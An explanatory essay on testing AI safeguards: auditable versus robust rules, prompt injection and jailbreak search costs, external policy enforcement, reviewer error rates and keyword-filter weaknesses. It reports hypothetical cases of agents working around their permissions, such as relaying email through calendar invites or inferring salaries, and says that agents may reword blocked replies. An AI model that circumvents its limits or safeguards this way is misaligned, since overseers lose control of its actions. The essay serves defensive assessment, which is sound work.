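# Why a safeguard that can be read and tested may still fail under attack

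## What "auditable" and "robust" mean for a safeguard

A safeguard is anything that people place around or inside an AI system to stop a stated harm. Some safeguards are learned behaviour, as when developers train a model to refuse certain requests or train a second model to screen the first one's inputs and outputs. Others are explicit rules applied by ordinary software, such as a filter that blocks listed words, a list of commands a program may run, or a policy on who may open which records. Explicit rules have a long history in computer security, and much of their appeal is that a person can read them, predict their results and repeat tests on them. These qualities make a rule auditable. Whether it is also robust, meaning that it still stops the harm when somebody works to get past it, is a separate question.

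At a 2025 Amazon Web Services conference, the company's director of applied science, Neha Rungta, asked whether an automated support agent should be free to refund $100 or $200 on its own, according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. A firm that prefers the lower figure might write the rule "The agent may issue a refund of up to $100 without a person's approval." Anyone who reads this rule knows that a $60 refund goes through and a $140 refund waits for approval, and could explain both outcomes to a customer. But the reader can't tell from it whether one customer can collect $100 twenty times, whether a voucher counts as a refund, or whether the agent has another tool that moves money.

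"Agent" has a fairly settled meaning in this setting. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools and lets it take discretionary actions. That software is called the harness. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, explained in its reply to NIST that the harness manages the model's prompts, formats its tool requests, and keeps the loop running until the task ends. Every action passes through the harness, so an operator can put permission rules there.

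Two common attacks on models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and that the model follows against its user's wishes.

### The two definitions

We can write the rule as a function R that maps each input x to a verdict, allow or block. An input can be a message, a file, or a proposed action with all its parameters. Let H be the set of inputs that lead to the harm if the system allows them.

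A rule R is auditable when a reader can work out and explain R(x) for any given x, and can repeat the rule's tests.

A rule is robust against a stated opponent when no strategy open to that opponent gets a harmful input past it with more than a stated probability ε. In symbols, for every strategy s in S,

Pr[ s produces an x in H with R(x) = allow ] ≤ ε,

where S contains everything that the opponent's knowledge, access and budget permit.

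Only the definition of robustness refers to the set H, so a reader can compute R(x) correctly without knowing whether x is harmful. The definitions also differ in who supplies x. In an audit, the reviewer or the author of the test cases chooses it, so a review of fifty inputs yields correct verdicts only on inputs that somebody thought to examine. A claim of robustness covers every input the opponent can find.

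Those two collections differ greatly in size. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 10^8 valid ways to combine them. One person reading each combination for ten seconds would need over thirty years without a break to read them all. The catalogue holds only fixed texts, so it leaves out methods that adjust an attack in response to what the target does.

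Even when a rule is deterministic, an attack's success can depend on chance, both in the opponent's search and in whether the model carries out an injected instruction on a given run. ε therefore means little without a stated budget. If every fresh attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an opponent with 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A deterministic rule also returns the same verdict on the same input, so an input that gets through once will get through again until somebody changes the rule.

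Some authors use "auditable" to describe the record of what a system did rather than the rule it applied. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves separate theorems for safety, meaning that the system preserves its declared conditions whatever the agents propose, and auditability, meaning that it records every decision faithfully. The safety guarantee covers only the declared conditions. The system also enforces badly specified conditions, a case the paper lists as out of scope.

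Neither property implies the other, and examples exist for all four combinations. The examples of unreadable safeguards are the learned and layered defences of commercial models, whose verdicts no one can derive by reading them. Timm and colleagues tested these defences in July 2026, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning ones that succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of serious misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattack. Random search over the catalogue found one for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

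| | Robust against the stated opponent | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditable** | A parameterised database query, which treats whatever a user types as a value and never as part of the command | A keyword filter, which misses a harmful request that contains none of the listed words |
| **Not auditable** | The safeguards of Claude Fable 5, against the fixed jailbreaks in the July 2026 tests | The safeguards of Grok 4.5, against the same jailbreaks |

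Each entry on the left holds only for a specific harm and a specific attacker. A parameterised query stops typed text from being run as a command, but it doesn't stop a clerk with a valid login from copying the customer list. The result for Claude Fable 5 is weaker still, because it rests on a sample of attacks, with no argument that it extends to others, and the testers say it guarantees nothing. The keyword filter's cell should worry reviewers most, because a rule there, such as a deny rule for a coding agent, can pass every test its authors wrote and still stop very little.

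### Where the pressure comes from

Adversarial pressure is the search for inputs or actions that a rule lets through. It has three sources, and a rule that withstands one may fail against another.

An outsider has no account on the system and attacks through the material the agent reads or the tools it uses, usually by prompt injection. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) assume a stronger outsider, who wrote the code of a tool the agent calls. The tool's description is harmless, but its code contains hidden behaviour that starts only on particular inputs or at a particular step in a longer task.

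A user who has legitimate access and wants something the developer forbids can retry, reword the request, or take it to a competitor's model after a refusal. Timm and colleagues worry about the spread in their results because safeguards that stop someone at one company do not stop them at the next.

The third source is the agent itself, and no one has to intend harm. An agent that meets a refusal may treat it as an obstacle to finishing its task and look for a way around it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, which isn't allowed to open the HR system, works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. In both cases the agent stays within its permissions, and each rule gives the result its author intended.

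Anthropic offers these as illustrations, not as incidents. It argues that NIST's existing guidance has categories for outside attackers and deliberate misuse but none for a working, uncompromised agent that finds a path nobody meant to authorise. NIST had at least named the problem two months earlier, when its notice listed uncompromised models among the risks on which it sought input. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) reports that AWS's *Reimagine 2026*, which draws on interviews with 154 executives, warns that agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules" and advises firms to set security limits outside the agent. Such interviews are better evidence of what firms worry about than of how often it happens. Later in 2026, though, ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* described a summer of incidents and breaches involving agents.

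The agent inside an internal scheduling tool will put pressure on any rule that blocks its task, even if no outsider or employee would attack the tool. This matters to an assessor because it rules out a firm's common excuse that nobody would bother to attack such a tool.

### The case for readable rules outside the model

An operator can write a rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's message. The rule is as easy to read as any refund limit in software, but the model determines on each request whether to follow it. AWS's *Agentic security* observes that the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next. By the definition above, a rule in a prompt is therefore legible but not auditable.

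In a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook from the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists argue that an AI agent's limits should be enforced outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their statement that "The model is never the control" and their warning that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They say an agent should not be able to open a record that the person it acts for cannot open through the normal application, and that software should filter results before they reach the model. For actions, they recommend default-deny, under which a policy engine refuses every tool call that no rule expressly permits. They call this the most critical design pattern in agent security.

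In an example from AWS, the login service writes an employee's department into a token when the employee logs in. The token travels with each request the agent makes, and the database releases only that department's records. If an injected instruction causes the agent to request finance records during a salesperson's session, the database withholds them. AWS's engineers conclude that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries", as Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) reports. The boundary is softer for the document store in the same example, where AWS filters by department at the application layer. AWS recommends separate stores for customers who need stricter isolation.

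External rules have several advantages that learned safeguards lack. A rule gives the same verdict on the same input every time, so a test result remains valid until the rule changes. When the rule gets a case wrong, a reader can find the clause responsible, change it, and rerun the old tests to see what else changed. The model also cannot argue its way past the rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) explains that the policy sits outside the text that the model reasons over, so an attacker cannot change its verdict through persuasion. The system in that paper also fails closed, meaning that an error in the policy engine blocks the action. The paper acknowledges that a policy tight enough to constrain an agent can easily stop it from doing its job.

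In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake wrote their policy as logical rules, one of which denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. They compared the rules with a hand-written scoring program and with a language model that read the same facts and policy instructions. All three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, so on that small set the readable rules were no more accurate than the language model. The rules' advantage was that a person could trace how they reached each verdict. On a separate task, deciding which of 16 tools to admit at all, the rules at their best misjudged two, for an accuracy of 88%.

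Gains are larger when the comparison is with no gate at all. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. Among calls that change something, the checks cut policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% in one comparison and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another. Each decision took microseconds and cost nothing. In the banking tests, which pair a user's task with an injected instruction, the agent tried to pay the attacker's account in 240 pairs, and the checks blocked every attempt. But in 2.8% of the banking pairs, and 7.9% with a second model, an injected instruction still caused a payment to a payee already in the account's history.

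AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that manipulating the model cannot bypass controls outside it. That is correct where those controls check every interaction, but a manipulated model can still propose something harmful that they allow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which discusses agents that rewrite their own instructions, favours giving fixed checks the controlling authority but concedes that they cannot judge meaning. It leaves that to a language model whose approval cannot override the checks.

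AWS has a commercial stake in this argument. Its account of the four principles ends by describing Bedrock AgentCore, the product in which it has built them, and Rittenhouse oversees three of the security products that AWS sells. ITPro reports that the company announced more controls for agents at its 2026 conference. The argument does not depend on who makes it, and Anthropic, whose main business is models, also holds that the harness and the execution environment determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. It adds that different layers catch different failures and that no layer should be relied on alone. But a vendor's assurance that a boundary holds does not replace testing it. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the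 agent runtime and the controls, customers still need their own ways to check that the controls work.

### The claim to write down first

Such a check requires a definite claim to refute, so an assessor should have that claim in writing before testing starts. It must state the harm, the attacker, the channels, the budget and the tolerable failure rate. For the refund rule, the claim might read as follows.

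> A customer will obtain more than $100 in a month without a person's approval, through any tool the agent can use, in at most 1% of campaigns. In each campaign, the customer knows the text of the rule, can reach the agent by chat, e-mail and attached documents, and can hold up to 200 conversations.

Writing the harm down can show reviewers gaps in the rule before they run any tests. The rule limits a single refund, but the claim concerns money leaving the company, so a reviewer who compares the two will ask about repeated refunds and vouchers. For misuse of a general-purpose model, the harm takes more work to specify. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), specialists in threat modelling write a set of requests that represents the main paths to harm.

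The description of the opponent should cover their knowledge, access and skill, and what they cannot touch. Ravindran and Deochake assume an opponent who controls a tool's code but cannot tamper with the operating system's kernel, the model's weights or the enforcement software. The last assumption should be checked in any real deployment, because a claim that relies on the policy file being safe fails if the agent can edit that file. The testers must be at least as well equipped as the attackers they stand in for, which is also a condition in the example safety case.

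Channels include both everything the opponent can write that the agent will read and every tool through which the harm could occur. An assessor who lists only the refund tool has tested a narrower claim than the one above.

An attacker's budget can be measured in money, attempts or hours, and how much the attacker can achieve with it depends on skill. On Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of building blocks, and 385 among 500 combinations that experts had composed from the same blocks.

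A failure rate should specify whether it counts messages or whole campaigns. As the calculation with 100 attempts showed, failing on 1% of messages is very different from failing in 1% of campaigns, and a company's finance department would care about the campaign rate. Even with no observed failures, an assessor relying on testing alone needs about 300 independent campaigns to conclude with 95% confidence that the true campaign rate is below 1%, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they therefore reported a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one rather than calling the model unbreakable.

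## Reading the rule: what reviewers find and what attackers learn

The easiest way to test a claim about a rule is to have somebody read it. But a reviewer who overlooks the possibility of repeated refunds will approve the refund limit, and her approval will look the same as it would for a sound rule. An assessor should therefore treat review as a measurement with an error rate.

To estimate how often reviewers find a flaw, researchers have planted flaws in program code and counted the reviewers who reported them. Safeguard policies differ from code, but both are texts that determine what a system does with an input, so the figures are a rough guide to how often reviewers would find a flaw in a policy.

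### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The change contained one of two flaws, both caused by accepting input without checking it. One version put text from the user straight into a database command, a textbook flaw called SQL injection. The other let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days and be credited instead of charged. The researchers did not mention security beforehand.

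Of the 80 people who received the textbook flaw, 52 reported it, compared with only 14 of the 66 who received the other flaw. A simple check on the input would have removed either flaw, and everything needed to spot it was on the screen. The main difference was that developers learn the database attack from textbooks, whereas they would have had to work out the vacation trick themselves. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This helped 13 more people find the textbook flaw and 7 more find the negative number, but the other 60 still didn't find theirs.

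Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the misses. The researchers also planted an ordinary programming bug and found no significant link between spotting it and spotting the vulnerability. Several people who missed the negative number said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Reviewers of a safeguard can make the same mistake by stopping after they find one real problem.

In a second experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave four groups of reviewers code that contained an encryption method with known weaknesses and an error message that revealed sensitive information. One group got no guidance on security, a second was asked to look for security problems, and the other two got the same request along with a checklist.

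| Planted flaw | Experiment | Found with no mention of security | Found with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's text enters a database command | Braz and colleagues | 65% | 81% |
| Negative number of vacation days | Braz and colleagues | 21% | 32% |
| Error message reveals sensitive information | *Less is More* | 3% | 46% |
| Weak encryption method | *Less is More* | 21% | 62% |

The last column has a slightly different meaning in each experiment. In the first, it adds the people who succeeded on a second look, after being warned that a flaw existed. In the second, it covers separate groups who knew only that the researchers were interested in security. The second experiment is closer to an ordinary review, in which nobody knows whether a flaw exists.

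One sentence of instruction therefore made a large difference, but the checklists brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored them to the flaws in the code. A participant in *Less is More* explained that "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Many developers seem to review this way. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what issues they look for, and 9 mentioned security. When the survey then raised security, 111 said that they always consider it. An assessor who hears that a policy "passed review" should find out what the reviewers were looking for, because approval from someone checking for clarity is very little evidence that the policy will withstand attack.

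Seniority is a poor substitute for that instruction. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings still needs checking. In the vacation experiment, years of professional experience had no significant effect, but people who reviewed code more often, or who thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code, did better.

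### What an approval is worth

Suppose reviewers receive 200 rules, half of which contain a flaw, and approve every rule in which they find no flaw. If they catch 65% of the flaws, they approve 135 rules, of which 35 (26%) are flawed. If they catch 21%, they approve 179 rules, of which 79 (44%) are flawed, only slightly below the 50% before review.

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw. If five reviewers each have an independent 21% chance of finding it, all five will miss it about 31% of the time (0.79^5 ≈ 0.31). But reviewers are seldom independent, so adding them usually helps less than this calculation implies. If all five learned about the same attacks from the same books, the others are likely to miss a flaw that one of them overlooks.

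Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with better security. They note an exception in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* found that Chromium files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Difficult and risky files may attract more reviewers, so this finding doesn't show that reviewers cause vulnerabilities. Still, the number of reviewers is weak evidence that a file is safe.

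None of these percentages will transfer directly to a company's own policy. The volunteers were reviewing unfamiliar code in which they had no stake, and developers may pay more attention to a system they maintain. But the changes were also short and self-contained, and longer ones are harder to review. A company can measure its own rate by planting a few flaws in a copy of the policy, including some that appear in no textbook, and counting how many its reviewers find. The same test works when the reviewer is a language model.

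### Errors in rules that people maintain

Administrators leave some errors in firewall rules for years, far longer than the hour or so reviewers had to find planted flaws. A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of written rules, and companies rarely let outsiders see those lists. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 lists collected in 2000 and 2001 from organisations in fields such as finance, energy and healthcare. He counted 12 kinds of error, such as letting any type of traffic in from outside or letting people manage the firewall itself over an unencrypted connection.

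Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets, and only one firewall had as few as one error. Almost 80% of the firewalls allowed both examples just given, which Wool called gross mistakes by any account. The errors broke well-established guidelines, and anyone who knew the guidelines could have found them by reading the file.

Wool's sequel, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), checked 84 rule sets for firewalls from two manufacturers for 36 kinds of error. More than 60% of the firewalls still had a rule that let some source send any type of traffic to any destination, even though new regulations had drawn more attention to how companies configured and audited their firewalls.

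Errors also increased with complexity. For one manufacturer's firewalls, Wool measured complexity as

FC = (number of rules × number of network connections) + number of named network objects,

where a named object is a machine or group of machines to which the rules refer. Across both manufacturers, a rule set had roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 of the 36 errors. A firewall with 200 rules, four connections and 200 objects has a complexity of 1,000, so the formula predicts 14 errors. At a complexity of 10,000 it predicts 22. In the 2004 sample, the only firewalls with three errors or fewer had very small rule sets, although two other small ones had at least six errors each.

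The samples may exaggerate the problem. These organisations had sought an audit, perhaps because they suspected trouble, and Wool had co-founded a company that sells software for such audits. He could also have undercounted errors, because he did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do and could count only departures from general good practice. A rule that followed every guideline but still exposed the payroll server would have counted as correct.

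The data is old but still relevant, because large companies still run firewalls with hundreds or thousands of rules that have built up over years of policy changes and staff turnover. An agent's permission policy can also grow this way, one exception at a time. Readers of a long policy will need help from software.

### A flaw that stayed in print for 17 years

Length is not the only obstacle, since expert readers can also miss a flaw in a very short text. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, with which two parties on a network can confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to Bob with his public key but only Bob can decrypt it. If the parties already know each other's public keys, the protocol has three messages. *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* sets them out in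 notation equivalent to this:

1. Alice → Bob: {N_A, Alice}, encrypted for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {N_A, N_B}, encrypted for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {N_B}, encrypted for Bob

Alice and Bob choose new random numbers, N_A and N_B, for each exchange. Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when N_A comes back, Alice infers that Bob is taking part. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when he receives N_B back. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* gives two aims: the last message should really come from Alice, and only Alice and Bob should know N_B.

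Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that an intruder could impersonate one party to another without breaking any encryption, even though the reasoning behind the protocol is easy to follow and seems complete.

The attack begins when Alice opens an ordinary exchange with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts its contents for Bob and sends them on, so Bob believes that Alice wants to talk to him. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory can't read it, but he forwards it to her. Alice finds her own number N_A in the reply, as she expects, and takes N_B to be Mallory's number. She sends N_B back encrypted for Mallory, who can now read it and use it to complete the exchange with Bob, and Bob concludes that he has confirmed Alice's identity.

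The repair adds Bob's name to his message, making it {N_A, N_B, Bob}. Alice then sees that the reply comes from Bob when she expected Mallory, and she stops.

Alice and Bob follow the protocol correctly throughout, so a reader who checks each message against its stated purpose finds nothing wrong. But readers mistakenly assumed that the two partners would be honest and that the attacker would be a stranger on the line between them. Accounts of such protocols also tended to say that if the parties are who they claim to be, they will end up sharing a secret. Alice's exchange with Mallory meets that condition, because both use their real identities. Nobody had asked what a dishonest partner could do with Alice's messages in a second conversation.

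Lowe describes in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* how a program, FDR, found the attack. FDR explored the possible behaviours of a small model of the system that included an intruder. The search did not assume an honest partner, as human readers had, so it tried sequences they had passed over. Lowe then used FDR to check the repaired version and proved that the result for the small model carried over to systems of any size. What such a machine-checked proof guarantees depends on its assumptions.

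An assessor can use the method without the software. For the refund agent, she would list everyone whose honesty the rule depends on, then suppose each in turn is hostile: the customer, the sender of an attached invoice, the supplier of a payment tool, and a colleague with permission to approve refunds. The colleague is the easiest to forget. A rule that requires approval for any refund above $100 depends on an honest approver, just as the protocol depended on an honest partner.

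### The attacker as a reader

Attackers can read rules too, and they start with the question that most reviewers in these experiments asked only when prompted. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will learn how their systems work. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, including that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short value that users can change, has to stay secret.

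Schroeder, the co-author of the flawed protocol, had helped bring the same idea into computer security. In 1975 he and Jerome Saltzer listed "open design" among their principles for protecting information in computers. They argued that a mechanism should still work when attackers know how it operates, as long as they lack a particular key or password. An enemy can learn the design by capturing equipment, bribing staff or taking software apart, and replacing a whole design after each leak is much slower and more expensive than replacing a key.

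A good cryptographic key is one of too many possible keys to try, isn't revealed by ordinary use, and can be replaced with an unrelated key. A word list has none of these properties. The list is both the design and the secret, and an attacker can learn something about it from every blocked or accepted message. He only needs to find out whether one wording of his request gets through, not recover the whole list. If the list leaks, the operator can't replace it with an unrelated one, because the harmful subject still has the same vocabulary.

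Some other rules do rely on something that works as a key. The policy on departmental records in AWS's example could be public, because someone who read it would still lack an employee's login token. An operator can also create a secret through random checks. Suppose the company announces in its refund policy that staff will examine a random 5% of refunds below $100. Customers know the rule but not which refunds staff will examine. Someone who makes twenty improper claims has a 64% chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The company can draw a new sample every day, so knowing yesterday's sample doesn't help an attacker predict today's.

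A third group of rules needs no key. For example, knowing how a parameterised database query works gives an attacker no new ability. An allow-list of commands belongs in this group if everything on it is harmless in every combination, which is hard to achieve. So for each rule, an assessor can ask what an attacker who has read it would still lack. Good answers include a credential or any way to reach the harm. If the attacker would lack nothing, the rule offers protection only until somebody learns its contents.

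An agent is often well placed to learn a safeguard's rules. It may be able to open the policy file, and each refusal shows it where a boundary lies. A detailed refusal helps a well-behaved agent choose a permitted route, but it also helps an agent looking for a way around the rules. Hiding the reason for a refusal would make agents less useful and might slow such a search only a little.

### When people adjust to a threshold

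Economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when people know a rule and change themselves to satisfy it. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues called this problem "strategic classification" in an influential 2016 paper. In their model, one side publishes a rule for sorting people, and those people then decide whether changing the features it examines is worth the expense or effort.

Suppose an operator scores applicants for access to a restricted tool and admits everyone with 70 points or more. Before anybody knows the rule, the score measures trustworthiness correctly. Admission is worth 10 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 2, perhaps in time spent on polishing the application. Polishing makes nobody more trustworthy. An applicant with score x gains from moving up to 70 when

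2(70 − x) ≤ 10, that is, when x ≥ 65.

(At exactly 65 the cost equals the gain, and we assume the applicant moves.) Everyone between 65 and 70 therefore moves to 70. The operator sees many applicants with exactly 70 points and cannot tell which of them had 70 to begin with.

In this simple case, raising the threshold to 75 fixes the rule. For applicants who start at 70, reaching 75 is just worth it, and for those who start lower it is not, so the operator again admits exactly the people who deserved admission. The threshold must rise by the gain divided by the cost per point, or 10/2 = 5 points.

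The repair makes trustworthy applicants worse off. Someone with a true score of 72 used to be accepted without spending anything, but must now spend 6 to reach 75, which cuts their benefit from 10 to 4. A trustworthy applicant who doesn't know that everyone else is polishing their scores will stay at 72 and be refused.

The repair also depends on everyone facing the same cost. If costs differ, it can let in the wrong people and shut out the right ones:

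| True score | Cost per point | With a threshold of 70 | With a threshold of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2 | Pays 8 and gets in | Would pay 18, stays out |
| 72 | 2 | Gets in free | Pays 6 and gets in |
| 72 | 4 | Gets in free | Would pay 12, stays out |
| 66 | 1 | Pays 4 and gets in | Pays 9 and gets in |

In the last two rows, the higher threshold excludes a trustworthy applicant who finds polishing hard and admits an untrustworthy one who finds it easy. Real attackers often resemble the second applicant because they have practice, can automate their attempts, and can share what works. An ordinary user whose harmless question triggers a filter may give up.

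Changing the score of a word filter takes almost no effort. If an attacker can gain a point for 0.01 units of effort and expects a benefit of 10 units, he can gain up to 1,000 points before the effort exceeds the benefit, so no threshold on a 100-point scale will stop him. Making such a filter stricter mostly burdens people with legitimate requests. It would work better to base the decision on something hard to fake, such as an institution's confirmation that an applicant works there, which is harder to produce than a paragraph in professional language. In the model, effort changes only the score, but if applicants gain points by completing security training that also makes them safer, the operator may welcome their response to the rule.

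### Publish the rule or keep it secret

An operator therefore has to decide who may read the rule. The Needham–Schroeder protocol is a good example of why to publish. Because its authors had published it, an outsider could find the flaw, explain it and propose a repair that everyone could check. If the protocol had been secret, its owners would have had to rely on their own reviewers, who might have shared the authors' assumption. An attacker with a leaked copy would have had no reason to report what he found. Publication also helps the people whom a rule affects. A customer who knows the refund limit can plan around it and dispute a wrong decision, and a threshold harms honest applicants less if they know where it is.

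The case for secrecy is better than cryptographers' slogans suggest, because many rules have no key that could stay secret if the rest were published. Publishing a word list gives attackers what they would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. Those trials take time and leave traces, so an operator who watches for them may be able to close an account before the attacker succeeds. In the claim about the refund rule, if the customer must spend 150 of his 200 conversations working out the rule, he has only 50 left in which to exploit it. Some governments still keep the ciphers for their classified information secret as an extra layer of protection, even though those ciphers may be strong enough to publish.

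Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that capable people will examine it. Experts studied the Needham-Schroeder protocol for 17 years before one of them reported the flaw. Far fewer experts will study a medium-sized insurer's deny-list, and some of its readers will have bad intentions. Openness improves security when capable people examine the rule and report what they find, and the operator responds, but if the operator ignores the reports, publishing the list helps only attackers.

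Much of the dispute goes away if the company decides whether to publish the rule separately from how to assess it. An assessor should assume that the attacker knows the rule, even if the company keeps it secret, because the assessor can't estimate how long the secret will last. Former employees remember rules, agents read configuration files, and even a repair can show attackers where the boundary has moved. Testers who are told how the safeguard works can evaluate it under the same assumption. Publishing a rule that holds up in this evaluation adds little risk. If the rule fails, secrecy may still give the company time to repair it, but the company should record that secrecy as a delay of unknown length, not as protection.

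Outside specialists can also review rules that are kept from the public. Wool's research depended on companies giving him their firewall rules under nondisclosure agreements. An operator of AI agents could similarly publish the purpose of its rules and the limits that users need to know, give the full text to independent reviewers with explicit instructions to look for attacks, and keep credentials and the choice of random checks secret. I would lean towards confidential review for a bare word list, because an attacker's only obstacle is not knowing the words, and few members of the public are likely to read the list. The case for publication is much stronger for an access policy that relies on credentials.

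## Comparing what a filter checks with what it is meant to stop

Publishing a word list lets people look for mistakes in it, but a list without mistakes can still test for the wrong thing. A keyword filter compares characters, whereas the harm lies in what a text tells its reader or what somebody does after reading it. In the earlier notation, R(x) depends on how x is spelled, even though its meaning determines whether it belongs to H. An assessor needs to know how far the inputs that R blocks differ from those in H, and can learn a good deal about this on paper before running any software.

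### Ten replies and one blocked word

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. Only staff may agree to give money back, so the shop wants to stop the assistant from promising it. A developer writes a rule that blocks every reply containing the letters "refund". Here are ten replies the assistant might give to different customers.

| | Reply | Promises money back? | Contains "refund"? |
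|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll refund your $40 today." | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "We'll reimburse you in full." | Yes | No |
| 3 | "The money will be in your account by Friday." | Yes | No |
| 4 | "Send the kettle back and it won't have cost you a cent." | Yes | No |
| 5 | "Yes, by Friday." (The customer asked whether she would get her $40.) | Yes | No |
| 6 | "I can't promise a refund. A colleague will decide." | No | Yes |
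| 7 | "You'll find our refund policy on your receipt." | No | Yes |
| 8 | "You can send the money by bank transfer." | No | No |
| 9 | "Your employer may reimburse you for work equipment." | No | No |
| 10 | "Yes, by Friday." (The customer asked whether her parcel would arrive.) | No | No |

The rule lets through four of the five promises and blocks two of the five harmless replies, including reply 6, which is exactly what the shop wants its assistant to tell a customer.

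The developer notices the promises that got through and lengthens the list. We can count again after each addition.

| Blocked words | Promises let through (of 5) | Harmless replies blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 4 | 2 |
| "refund", "reimburse", "money" | 2 | 4 |
| The same three and "back" | 1 | 4 |
| The same four and "yes" | 0 | 5 |

The first addition stops two promises and two harmless replies, so the rule still gets six of the ten replies wrong. Adding "back" stops reply 4 without blocking any more harmless replies in the table, though in a real shop it would also block "Welcome back" and "We'll get back to you tomorrow". The list stops the last promise only when it blocks all ten replies. Even then, it would miss "We'll reverse the charge on your card", which contains none of the five words.

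Replies 5 and 10 have the same text, so any rule that examines only the reply must treat them alike and get one of them wrong. The developer could distinguish them by making the rule examine the customer's question too, but customers can ask for their money in as many ways as an assistant can promise it, so the developer would have a second list to maintain.

### Why the list keeps growing

Each word added to the filter stops only the promises that contain it. Developers naturally begin with words that appear in many promises and few other messages, such as "refund". The remaining promises use more everyday words, which are also common in harmless replies, so later additions tend to stop fewer promises and block more of those replies. Suppose an unauthorised promise costs the shop $40 and a wrongly blocked reply costs $2 in staff time. Adding a word saves money if it blocks fewer than 20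 harmless replies for every promise it stops. The word "yes" would almost certainly block too many, though "reimburse" may well be worth adding.

On these grounds, a shop could reasonably keep a short list for ordinary traffic, but the calculation holds only if promises keep the same wording after the rule changes. A customer who wants a written promise can ask the assistant to rephrase it, and an assistant whose reply is blocked may reword it without being asked. Promises then get through in words that aren't on the list, while the list still blocks harmless replies that nobody has a reason to reword.

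The people a filter wrongly blocks may not know it exists. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter prevented residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. A developer can add an exception for one town, but other names and technical terms will cause the same problem, and the exceptions become another list to review.

### Tests that share the list's vocabulary

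Suppose the developer tests the original one-word rule on forty new replies. Twenty are promises such as "You'll get a refund on Monday", and twenty are about opening hours and delivery. The rule gets all forty right, although it got six of the ten replies in the table wrong.

Every promise in the test contains "refund", so the rule was bound to catch them all, and the test shows only that the software can match the word. The rule would still score 100% if only a quarter of the promises the assistant makes in practice contained it. This can happen by accident, because a developer who thinks of "refund" when writing the rule will probably think of it again when writing the tests.

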